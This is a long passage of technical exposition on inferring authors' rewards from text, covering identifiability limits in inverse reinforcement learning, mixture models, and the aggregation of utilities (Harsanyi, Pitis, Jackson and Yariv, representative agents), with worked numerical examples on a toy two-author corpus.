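Knowing how a person reached a decision might help us identify the aim behind it. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and think Bob will probably lose, given her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think he will win because he seems confident. These rewards are exact opposites, but both can lead to the same call through different calculations. We could tell them apart if we knew what each step in Alice's reasoning represented, but a corpus records only the call.

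People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they didn't get from observing behaviour. For a population, we could give type A and type B one reward and two planners, or two rewards and one planner. Both explanations fit the same text, so our choice between them depends on these assumptions.

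### When the assumed standard is wrong

Most methods assume a planner, usually a Boltzmann-rational one, and then solve for the reward. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate assumption yields a mostly accurate reward. In one experiment they review, the error in the reward shrank as the assumed model of behaviour improved. Another showed that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

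We have many chances to make that second mistake with text. In our model, every author can choose any word in the vocabulary, so someone who never writes "perspicacious" appears to dislike the word, when they may not know it.

The Boltzmann standard can also give a slip a higher reward than a deliberate choice. Suppose that in some position a writer types "teh" for "the" once in 1,000 times and deliberately writes "thine" once in 10,000. The reward for "teh" is then higher than the reward for "thine" by ln 10, or about 2.30, even though the writer would correct "teh" on rereading and keep "thine".

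Impatience can also make people act against their own plans. Exponential discounting, which the columnist example used, multiplies a reward by the same factor for every step of delay. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1 point, exercising costs 16 and the benefits are worth 30, while going home is worth nothing. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth

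−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting and exact maximization would conclude that this person likes joining gyms at least as much as going straight home. Similarly, someone who announces a ten-part series and writes two parts would appear to enjoy announcing things. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. Skalse and Abate prove that for any other kind, behaviour doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the right optimal policy, even when the observer knows how the person discounts.

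### One reward with individual differences

If we assume a planner anyway, we still have to decide how much the rewards of different authors may vary. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, start from the idea that tennis players all want to win but have different styles. They give demonstrator i the reward

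Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ,

where R₀ is a task reward that everyone shares, Sᵢ is a reward for i's strategy and αᵢ is its weight. Their method fits both parts at once and penalizes large strategy rewards, which pushes whatever the demonstrators have in common into R₀.

They tested it on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole, with 20 strategies, and on a simulated one-legged robot that could hop or crawl. The learned task rewards had correlations with the true ones of 0.998 for the cart and 0.943 for the robot. A standard method that fits one reward to everyone reached 0.51 and 0.89, because it did not fully separate the task from some of the strategies. In another test, ten people guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. The trained robot hit 83 per cent of the balls it received, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90 per cent.

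The method needs a label for each strategy and assumes that every demonstrator puts the task first. It would also produce a shared reward for people who have no task in common. With β set to 1, type A's reward for Y is 2.20 higher than its reward for N, and type B's is 2.20 lower. The shared reward's difference between Y and N is 0.44 if we minimize the average squared deviation over all documents, and 2.20 if we minimize the average absolute deviation. The second choice treats type A's aim as the common task and type B's as an eccentric strategy. Each author's total reward is the same either way, so we can't determine from the text which shared part is right.

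People can also have the same reward and differ only in patience. Suppose two writers both want readers, and a quick post gets 10 readers today while an essay gets 30 in two weeks. The writer who discounts by a factor of 0.9 a week values the essay at 24.3 readers and writes it. The writer with a factor of 0.5 values it at 7.5 and writes the quick post.

Yao and colleagues study experts of this kind, and mention doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. Two experts may not be enough to determine the discount factors. More experts help because, with n situations and k actions, each new expert adds nk equations but only n + 1 unknowns, a value for each situation and a discount factor. In one test with three experts, one of Yao and colleagues' algorithms estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which were inaccurate but in the right order.

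This advantage depends on the shared reward. If every expert could also have a private reward for each action in each situation, each expert would add at least as many unknowns as equations, and any discount factors would fit. So we can measure authors' patience from their writing only if we assume that they want the same things.

### One reward for each group

Authors may instead fall into K groups, each with its own reward. Multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning looks for the groups and their rewards together. Monica Babes and colleagues proposed in 2011 to do this by expectation-maximization, which works as follows:

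1. Guess a share and a reward for each group, and compute the policy that each reward implies.
2. For each document, use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each group wrote it, as we did earlier for authors.
3. Set each group's share to its average probability over all documents.
4. Refit each group's reward, counting each document in proportion to the probability that the group wrote it.
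5. Repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

We can try this on the two-author corpus, assuming that each group treats both positions alike. Suppose there are two equal groups that write Y with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The document YY then has probability 0.36 under the first group and 0.16 under the second, so we assign 69 per cent of it to the first group. We split YN and NY equally between the groups and assign 31 per cent of NN to the first. One round gives the following changes.

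| | First guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| First group's share | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| First group's probability of Y | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Second group's probability of Y | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| First group's reward for Y minus its reward for N | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Second group's reward for Y minus its reward for N | −0.41 | −0.33 |

The number of groups also doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) gives each existing group a prior weight equal to the number of other documents in it, and gives a possible new group a fixed weight. If that fixed weight is 1 and there are 999 other documents, the prior probability that a given document starts a new group is 0.001. A group that loses all its documents disappears.

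In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) model an agent that, at each step, keeps its current reward or switches to another, with fixed probabilities. They applied the model to mice that roamed a maze of 127 locations for seven hours, fitting it to 80 per cent of the trajectories and testing its predictions on the rest. For ten thirsty mice, two rewards scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. One led the mice straight to the water and the other led them back to the entrance. The water reward dominated early on, and mice switched from it to the entrance reward more often than the reverse. The model predicted the held-out behaviour better than one in which the reward changed smoothly.

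In another of their experiments, thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed from time to time. The criterion allowed either two or three rewards, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because that number was easier to interpret biologically. They called one of the resulting intentions "disengaged". In this state, mice mostly stayed with a spout that had just given water but chose almost randomly after an error. They chose correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent in the best state. These mice may have wanted water just as much but been less attentive. The model explains every change in behaviour by a change of reward, so it can't represent a change in attention. Dividing a corpus into groups in the same way would assign a separate aim to people who write when tired.

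### A different reward for every author

We can also drop the groups and let each author's reward come from a continuous distribution, as in a mixed logit. We can recover such a distribution exactly if we observe the right choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved this for people who choose between lotteries and maximize expected utility, and Lin (2026) gives a short proof of their theorem in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*.

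Suppose each reporter values the front page at 1, an inside page at u and rejection at 0, where u varies between reporters. A safe article always gets an inside page, while a risky one makes the front page with probability t and is otherwise rejected. A reporter writes the risky article if t is greater than u, so the share of reporters who write it is the share whose u is below t. Varying t from 0 to 1 therefore gives the whole distribution of u. With more outcomes, similar comparisons give the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, which is enough to determine their joint distribution.

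Lin shows that the distribution can still be recovered if people also differ in how averse they are to disappointment. In a slightly different generalization of expected utility, the distribution can't be recovered when there are four or more prizes. A corpus is further from these ideal conditions because it doesn't record how likely the writers thought each outcome was, so a reporter who overestimates the chance of making the front page looks like one who cares little for an inside page.

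### Populations that look the same

Without lotteries, even unlimited data on choices may not reveal who wants what. The economist Peter Fishburn gave an example with four options, the smallest number for which this can happen. Let a be an email in English, b an email in French, c a text message in English and d a text message in French. The example compares two populations, each split into two equal halves.

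| | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First population | a > b > c > d | b > a > d > c |
| Second population | a > b > d > c | b > a > c > d |

In the first population, half the people prefer English in both media and half prefer French in both. In the second, everyone prefers one language for emails and the other for text messages. When a menu contains both emails, half of each population chooses a and half chooses b. When it contains only one email, everyone chooses that email. When it contains only the two text messages, half chooses c and half chooses d. Both populations, and any mixture of them, therefore make the same choices from every menu, so these choices are consistent with any share of people from zero to a half ranking the options a > b > c > d.

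Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, prove that two populations make the same choices if and only if a finite series of swaps like this one turns one into the other. One remedy is to allow only a set of rankings for which no two mixtures give the same choices. Linearly independent sets have this property, but Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that as the number of options grows, they contain only a vanishingly small fraction of all rankings.

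It helps more to assume Luce's rule. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by using Luce's rule to choose the top option, then the next from those that remain, until every option is ranked. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) examine when complete rankings reveal the groups in a population where each group has its own weights for the options. With k groups and at most 2k − 1 options, a different set of groups can fit some populations' rankings equally well. Two groups can always be recovered from complete rankings of four or more options, except for which group is labelled first.

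They also prove that ambiguous cases are vanishingly rare when there are m ≥ 6 options and at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! groups. With ten options, the result covers up to 24 groups, although ambiguous cases exist whenever there are six or more.

An earlier study found four voting blocs in Irish election data with five candidates. Zhao and colleagues point out that this case doesn't meet the conditions for either of their positive results, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

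Incomplete rankings provide less information than complete ones. A theorem in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) implies that comparisons between two options at a time can't always identify even two groups, however many options there are. Authors rarely rank their options at all; they choose one word and leave no record of their second choice.

The two-author corpus has a similar ambiguity. If each group treats both positions alike, the corpus provides only two independent numbers, the frequency of Y (0.58) and the frequency of YY (0.49). But there are three unknowns, the share of authors in one group and each group's probability of writing Y. Two equal groups with probabilities of 0.972 and 0.188 would produce the same frequencies, up to rounding, as the true groups, type A and type B. The differences in reward between Y and N would then be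 3.54 and −1.46 instead of 2.20 and −2.20. Expectation-maximization could return either answer, depending on its first guess.

### What long documents add

A third token would distinguish the true groups from the equal groups, because the true groups would write YYY in 43.8 per cent of documents and the equal groups in 46.2 per cent. A longer document contains more choices by the same person, so it shows which choices go together. In Fishburn's example, seeing the same people write both an email and a text message would be enough to tell the two populations apart, because each person's two messages would always be in the same language in the first population and never in the second.

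Economists get this information from panel data, which follow the same people over time. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) find that one-off choices from varying menus only bound the share of people with each preference, while panel data can determine those shares. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) similarly finds that joint choices from a few menus can be enough if we restrict the preferences suitably.

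Long documents also help assign each text to a group. If a document has nine Ys and one N, the odds that a type A author wrote it are about 65 million to one. Real text seldom justifies such confidence. For example, an article about cricket may use "wicket" 30 times, and a model that doesn't account for topic would count each use as separate evidence about the author.

Documents of any length are only evidence about each group's policy. We can learn from them that type B authors exist and how they write, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, we can't learn from them why type B authors write that way. They may want N, or they may want Y and be reliably wrong about how to get it.

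### Several aims in one document

All these models assign a single reward to each document, or at least to each passage. Quotation breaks a document into passages by different people, and a model with switching rewards, like the one for mice, could in principle find the boundaries. But in that model the next reward depends only on the current one, so if two commentators quote the same politician, the model can't use who was writing before the quotation to infer who is writing after it. A quoted sentence can also serve two aims, since the politician said it to win votes and the commentator may repeat it to turn voters against the politician.

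Errors in fiction can be deliberate. A novelist who writes an unconvincing lie for a clumsy liar has portrayed the character well. Fitting a reward to the character's words would wrongly suggest that the novelist is either an incompetent deceiver or wants to be caught.

Editing can combine two people's choices in a single word. Suppose an editor changes half of a type B author's Ns to Y. The published text then has Y with probability 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, and the fitted reward is almost equal for the two letters, even though the author strongly prefers N and the editor favours Y. An editor who corrects spelling also removes the slips that would have helped us distinguish a careless writer from a careful one.

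Joint authors may take turns, argue over each sentence or divide up the chapters. Ten groups of authors can form 45 kinds of mixed pairs, and we could treat each kind as a separate group with its own policy. We could then fit a reward to each, but that reward would describe a compromise, which may depend as much on who had the final say as on what either author wanted.

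## Averaging the authors' values instead of their behaviour

If we knew every author's reward, we could average the rewards, weighting each by its author's share of the documents, and have a single agent optimize the average. This agent could write very different texts from those in the population mixture, which averages the authors' behaviour.

In the two-author corpus, with β set to 1, type A's reward is 2.20 higher for Y than for N, and type B's is 2.20 lower. The weighted average reward is therefore higher for Y by 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.44 at each position. A Boltzmann-rational agent with this average reward writes Y with probability 0.61 every time.

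| Document | Type A | Type B | Population mixture | Agent with the averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YY | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| YN | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| NY | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| NN | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The agent writes one of the mixed documents, YN or NY, 48 per cent of the time, although each type of author does so only 18 per cent of the time. Averaging mostly cancels strong but opposite preferences, so the agent has little preference between the letters, whereas the mixture keeps both preferences at full strength in different documents.

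Here each author's total reward for a document is the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant. Averaging the rewards therefore gives the weighted geometric mean of the authors' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, whereas the mixture is the weighted arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is low if any sizeable group almost never writes the text. Before rescaling, YY has a geometric mean of only 0.14 because type B authors rarely write it. For the mixed documents, both means are 0.09.

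Changing the weights wouldn't make the averaged reward fit the corpus. Neither author's reward depends on earlier tokens, so the agent's interaction term is zero for any weights, while the corpus's is 2.99.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

An averaged reward might still be a sensible objective, even if it doesn't explain the corpus. The best-known argument for it comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises for a fixed population and a ranking of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes:

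- Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they must be equally good overall, so overall utility can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages each person's expected utility, and it must average overall utility in the same way. Since this must hold for every mixture, overall utility must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant.

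For example, compare the document YN with a coin toss between YY and NN. Type A authors expect one Y from either, and type B authors expect one N from either, so all of them are indifferent. The averaged reward also scores the two equally, since YN earns 0.44 and the coin toss earns the average of 0.88 and zero. The log-probability reward gives YN −2.41 and the coin toss −0.91, a large difference between options that every author values equally. The reward that fits the corpus therefore can't be a weighted sum of the authors' rewards.

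Someone who cares about equality might reject the Pareto condition here, because YN gives both types of author half of what they want, while the coin toss always leaves one type with nothing. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to object to applying the condition to lotteries.

Harsanyi's theorem has been proved. His original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors gave correct ones. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion still holds approximately if a decision maker violates the Pareto condition only slightly.

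### Whose units?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utilities get. We can multiply one person's utilities by ten without changing how that person ranks any lottery, so the numbers for different people have no common unit. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, even if we accept that these utilities measure well-being.

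In the two-author corpus, we put both types' rewards in the same unit by setting β to 1. But behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward. If type B authors have a β of 0.5, their reward for N must be 4.39 higher than their reward for Y to explain the same text. The weighted average then favours N by 0.44 instead of favouring Y. Using one β for everyone treats less consistent choices as weaker preferences, so careless authors have less influence on the average.

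In his dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi accepts that we can't add utilities without a common unit, but argues that people compare them all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He says we do this by estimating how someone with another person's tastes, education and experience would feel in a given position. These estimates are often wrong, especially across cultures, but he argues that this doesn't make them meaningless. He concedes that some comparisons may be impossible, such as judging how much other people really enjoy a very esoteric form of abstract art.

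In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for a common unit of utility outside people's minds. Two people's utilities have the same unit if some change to the world, such as adding a fixed amount of a good, raises both utilities by one point wherever they start. More than one such unit may exist, and different units generally lead to different group rankings. Suppose a type A author would give up 10 readers or £5 to write Y instead of N, and a type B author would give up 10 readers or £10 to write N instead of Y. The weighted average favours Y by 2 when utility is measured in readers, but N by 1 when it is measured in pounds.

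Caradonna and Raines prove that, for people who maximize expected utility and have sufficiently varied preferences, only three methods of aggregation, and simple combinations of them, use a common unit. The first is Harsanyi's sum. The second, relative utilitarianism, scales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding, and would rank YY first because type A authors are the majority. The third, the Nash social welfare function, multiplies people's gains over a reference outcome. If that outcome is each author's least favourite document, YN and NY come first, because YY and NN each give some authors a gain of zero.

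### Work, play and different discount factors

Even with agreed units, averaging can fail when people discount the future differently. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives the example of an agent with two aims. Each day it either plays, which earns 0.5 points for one aim, or works, which earns 0.3 points for the other. The discount factor is 0.5 a day for play and 0.9 for work. The agent values each plan by adding up its discounted points for both aims.

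| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But the agent faces the same choice with the same values every day, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

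Pitis proves that this problem is general. If the group's preferences depend only on the current state, no method of combining individual preferences can satisfy all of the following conditions. The individual and group preferences must obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group must be indifferent whenever every individual is. Preferences must also be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions are the same as tomorrow's. The method must work for any individual preferences and give every individual some influence.

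The conflict arises because, by Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is a weighted sum of individual values, with the same weights wᵢ in every state. In the group's value today, individual i's value tomorrow therefore has weight wᵢγᵢ, where γᵢ is that individual's discount factor. But dynamic consistency requires this weight to be wᵢγ, where γ is the group's discount factor. Since no wᵢ is zero, every γᵢ must equal γ, so the individuals must all be equally patient.

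Pitis's solution is to multiply each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor after every step, so the weights depend on history. In the example, the weights of play and work both start at 1 and fall to 0.5 and 0.9 by the second day. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing for one more day and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent works as planned. The agent only has to remember one extra number for each aim.

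The drawback is that the aim whose future rewards are discounted least gradually outweighs the others. After ten days, work has about 357 times the weight of play, and the agent still follows its first-day preferences. Pitis proposes a compromise that mixes some of the current weights back in at each step. In a variant where the agent comes to value occasional play, one setting of this compromise has it play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. Judged by the agent's first-day preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for the best plan.

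### Consistency without invariance

The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv obtained a similar impossibility result for groups that share a stream of consumption. In their working paper, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8, and they maximize the sum of their utilities. Offered 10 points each today or 15 each tomorrow, they choose today, because 10 points each are worth 20 in total and the later points are worth 15 × 1.3 = 19.5. If both options are a day later, they choose to wait, because the later points are worth 13.35 and the earlier ones 13. Each discounts at a constant rate, but together they are present-biased, meaning they are more impatient about immediate rewards than about later ones.

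A group can't avoid this by averaging its members' discount factors. Suppose one member has a discount factor of 0, another has 1, and the group uses 0.5. A proposed change to a stream of three equal payments would add 1 to the first, subtract 6 from the second and add 6 to the third. Each member values the change at 1, but the group values it at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects it, even though both members want it.

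*Collective dynamic choice* (2015) proves that if people's discount factors differ, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences, not just a weighted sum, must either follow one person or be time-inconsistent. Voting fails differently, because every non-dictatorial method can produce cycles in which a group prefers one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

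In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose on behalf of others. In the working paper, 60 subjects chose for groups whose members had assigned discount factors, so nobody had to wait for a payment. In one pair of questions, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9. The immediate option gave them 105 cents each, while the delayed option gave them 32 and 144. When both options came one period later, the earlier option gave them 21 and 95 cents, and the later one gave them 6 and 130. More than a third of the subjects chose the earlier option in the first question and the later one in the second. Across all such questions, 75 per cent of the subjects were present-biased, and only one was time-consistent.

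Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency is too strict. They separate three properties:

- Time consistency means that a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- Time invariance means that the ranking of future plans doesn't depend on the date.
- Stationarity means that, on a given date, delaying two plans equally doesn't change which one ranks higher.

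Any two of these imply the third. A group whose members discount differently can't have stationary preferences unless it follows one person, so it must give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition requires both stationarity and invariance. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of utilities stays time-consistent if each person's weight is proportional to its starting value times βᵢ^τ, where βᵢ is the person's discount factor and τ is the time that has passed. Pitis later derived the same rule for rewards. If Constantine and Patience use it, they still take 10 points today over 15 tomorrow, but tomorrow they will prefer to wait, as they planned.

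Whether a group should prefer consistency depends on the case. Millner and Heal imagine twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha, who divide an inheritance equally at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share. A time-invariant planner would divide the remaining money equally again, taking some of Bertha's savings, while a time-consistent planner would let Bertha keep them. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha. But when successive generations decide how much of a country's oil to extract, each is likely to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, so time invariance may describe their decisions better.

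They also argue that the laboratory study tested stationarity instead of time consistency, because subjects made only one-off choices. To test consistency, an experimenter would have to deliver the first period's outcome and then ask the same subject to choose again. The study is therefore strong evidence that people who choose for a varied group don't have stationary preferences, but it doesn't show that they would abandon their own plans.

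### Authors who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, consider a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing.

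An earlier paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) by Critch and Russell, proves that no fixed weights produce this policy. Alice always gets the cake if her weight is above two thirds, Bob always gets it if her weight is below one third, and they share it if her weight is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot can break ties by colour, but either Alice or Bob still expects less than 27.

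A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs. Desai and colleagues prove that such a policy must weight person j's expected utility, after a series of observations o, in proportion to

wⱼ Pⱼ(o),

where Pⱼ(o) is the probability that person j gave to those observations. With equal starting weights, a red cake gives Alice nine times Bob's weight. If people share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and Harsanyi's formula returns.

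They tested the rule in a simulated grid with two goals. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted goal 2 and believed moves failed a fifth of the time. The agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. In another run, its first move failed, so the first principal's weight immediately fell to zero.

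Desai and colleagues compare this to settling a bet, and admit it is a little counterintuitive that people who predict better gain more influence over the goals. Pitis objects that such a policy can be bad for the group if the agent knows more than the people it serves. For example, if the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it can tell that their bet will give Alice and Bob 15 each on average, while sharing would give them 20 each.

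### What carries over to text

Different discount factors cause no inconsistency within a single document, because the prefix already contains the history that Pitis's solution needs. If t is the number of tokens in prefix h, we can define the group's reward as

r(h, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ γᵢᵗ rᵢ(h, a)

and discount no further. The agent's total for a document is then the weighted sum of the authors' discounted totals, so it never has a reason to change its plan partway through.

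For example, suppose type A authors discount by 0.5 per token and type B authors by 0.9. The averaged reward favours Y by 0.44 for the first token and N by 0.13 for the second, so an exact maximizer writes YN. If it went back to the original weights after the first token, it would write YY. Real authors probably don't discount by the token, but they may differ in how long they will wait for readers, sales or a reputation.

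The problem can return when a system writes many documents. If every document starts from an empty prefix, the system can't distinguish the first from the hundredth. If it chose between work and play once per document and kept no record of earlier documents, it would therefore procrastinate forever.

Differences in belief matter less when one agent writes the whole text. Appending a given token to a prefix always produces the same next prefix, so the authors can't disagree about what the agent will observe. They can disagree about how the text will affect readers, and the agent would have to calculate each author's expected reward using that author's own beliefs. The weights on the authors' rewards shift only when the agent receives something it didn't write, such as a reader's reply. The prefix records that reply, so a reward that depends on the prefix can account for the shift.

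Those weights have the same form as the ones in the next-token rule, but Desai and colleagues use them to decide how much each person's wishes count, whereas in the next-token rule they measure how likely each author is to have written the document. We can combine the two approaches by averaging the authors' rewards for the second token using the weights from the next-token rule. A Boltzmann-rational agent then writes Y as the second token with probability 0.87 after Y and 0.17 after N, compared with 0.845 and 0.214 in the corpus. This is much closer to the corpus than the 0.61 that fixed weights give in both cases, but only because the agent is now mostly guessing which author it is imitating and adopting that author's reward.

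The prefix doesn't help with the choice of units. Documents show which words people chose and may mention pay or readers, but they don't show whether one author's strong preference should count for more than another's mild one. Whoever builds the averaged reward has to decide that, and the decision can determine whether the agent prefers Y or N.

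## Whom a reward fitted to the whole population represents

Averaging the authors' rewards requires knowing each author's reward and choosing a common unit. Fitting one reward to everyone's pooled behaviour avoids both steps. Economists have long done something similar in many of their models, replacing millions of consumers with a single "representative individual" who maximizes one utility function and whose purchases match the real consumers' total.

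A model that treats a population as a single maximizer can be used to claim that the population as a whole behaves as that maximizer would, and that whatever this imaginary maximizer prefers is better for the real people. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that the first claim is seldom justified, and that the second can be false even when the first is true.

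### Buying like one person

Suppose we move £1 from one consumer to another and keep all prices the same. If total purchases depend only on total income, they can't change, so the person who gains the pound must spend it exactly as the person who lost it would have. This means everyone must divide each extra pound between goods in the same way, however rich they are. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace this condition to work by Antonelli in 1886, and William Gorman developed it in 1953.

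Few populations meet Gorman's condition. If one person always spends a quarter of their income on books and another always spends half, moving £100 from the first to the second raises spending on books by £25. Chiappori and Ekeland report that household spending surveys provide strong evidence against the condition. Shifting documents from one type of author to another similarly changes the frequencies in a corpus. If type A authors wrote 70 per cent of the two-author corpus instead of 60, the frequency of Y would rise from 0.58 to 0.66.

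A representative is easier to find if each person's share of total income never changes. If the two book buyers always have equal incomes, together they spend three eighths of their total income on books. A single person with that total income who always spent three eighths of it on books would spend the same amount, although neither buyer spends that fraction.

Without restrictions of this kind, almost any pattern of total demand is possible. Kirman describes results from the 1970s by Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu, which imply that a population of ordinary maximizers may choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available, something no single maximizer with strict preferences would do. Conversely, in an example by Grandmont, people's spending habits vary so widely that their total demand looks like that of a textbook consumer, even if they maximize nothing and merely stay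 within their budgets.

### Preferring what every member opposes

A representative can match total purchases at every price and income and still be wrong about what is good for people. Suppose Ann and Ben always have equal incomes, at first £100 each, and the price of a loaf rises from £1 to £3. We can calculate how much extra income each would need at the new price to be as well off as before. For each small rise in price, we add the rise multiplied by the number of loaves the person buys at that point, given the compensation so far.

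| | Loaves bought as price rises from £1 to £2 | Income needed at £2 | Loaves bought as price rises from £2 to £3 | Income needed at £3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | £112 | 5 | £117 |
| Ben | 8 | £108 | 8 | £116 |
| Representative | 10 | £110 | 5 | £115 |

The representative buys the average of what Ann and Ben would buy at the representative's income. When a loaf costs £2 and that income is £110, Ann would buy 2 loaves and Ben 8, so the representative buys 5. But it would take £112 to compensate Ann, and at that income she would buy 5 loaves. If the price rises to £3 and both incomes rise to £115.50, the representative is better off, but Ann and Ben are both worse off.

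Kirman makes the same point with a diagram of two people and two budgets, and credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison in 1984. In *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, Jerison (1997) notes that the disagreement in that example was tiny, and that less than 0.5 per cent of total income would have removed it. He then constructs a much larger disagreement, in which all the consumers need 56 per cent more income than the representative to make up for the doubling of a price. This newer example involves a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. Ann and Ben's example also depends on unusually strong reactions to income, because Ann buys three more loaves when she has only £2 more.

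The claims about behaviour and welfare are both true if a planner distributes income at every price to maximize some measure of social welfare. Total demand then matches that of a representative consumer with the planner's preferences. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that a representative can exist even when the distribution of income maximizes no such measure. In a corpus, authors' shares of the text depend on how much they write and whose text the developers collect, and nobody sets these shares to maximize the authors' welfare.

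### Representatives of the same kind as the members

In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (2018), Jackson and Yariv give each person a utility V(x; a), where x is an outcome and a is a characteristic such as patience or risk aversion. They ask when a weighted average of these utilities equals V(x; ā) for some value ā, which would give the representative a utility of the same form as the members'.

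If everyone shares the same outcome, and utility rises or falls steadily with a for at least one outcome, this works for every mixture of people only if

V(x; a) = h(a) f(x) + g(x).

If people have separate outcomes and the representative receives the average, the condition is stricter. Utility must then be linear in the outcome, and *a* can only add a constant.

Most utilities that economists use fail both tests. For example, one person might have a constant relative risk aversion of 0.2 and another a constant 0.8. If we average their utilities with equal weights, Jackson and Yariv's formula gives a relative risk aversion of 0.5 for a reward of 1 but only 0.24 for a reward of 100, so the averaged utility becomes less risk-averse as the reward grows, even though neither person does.

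Both authors in the two-author corpus pass the test for shared outcomes, because each one's reward is a personal coefficient times the number of Ys. Their representative is the agent with the averaged reward. As we saw, that agent doesn't reproduce the corpus, so a population can have a representative in this sense that its pooled behaviour doesn't reveal.

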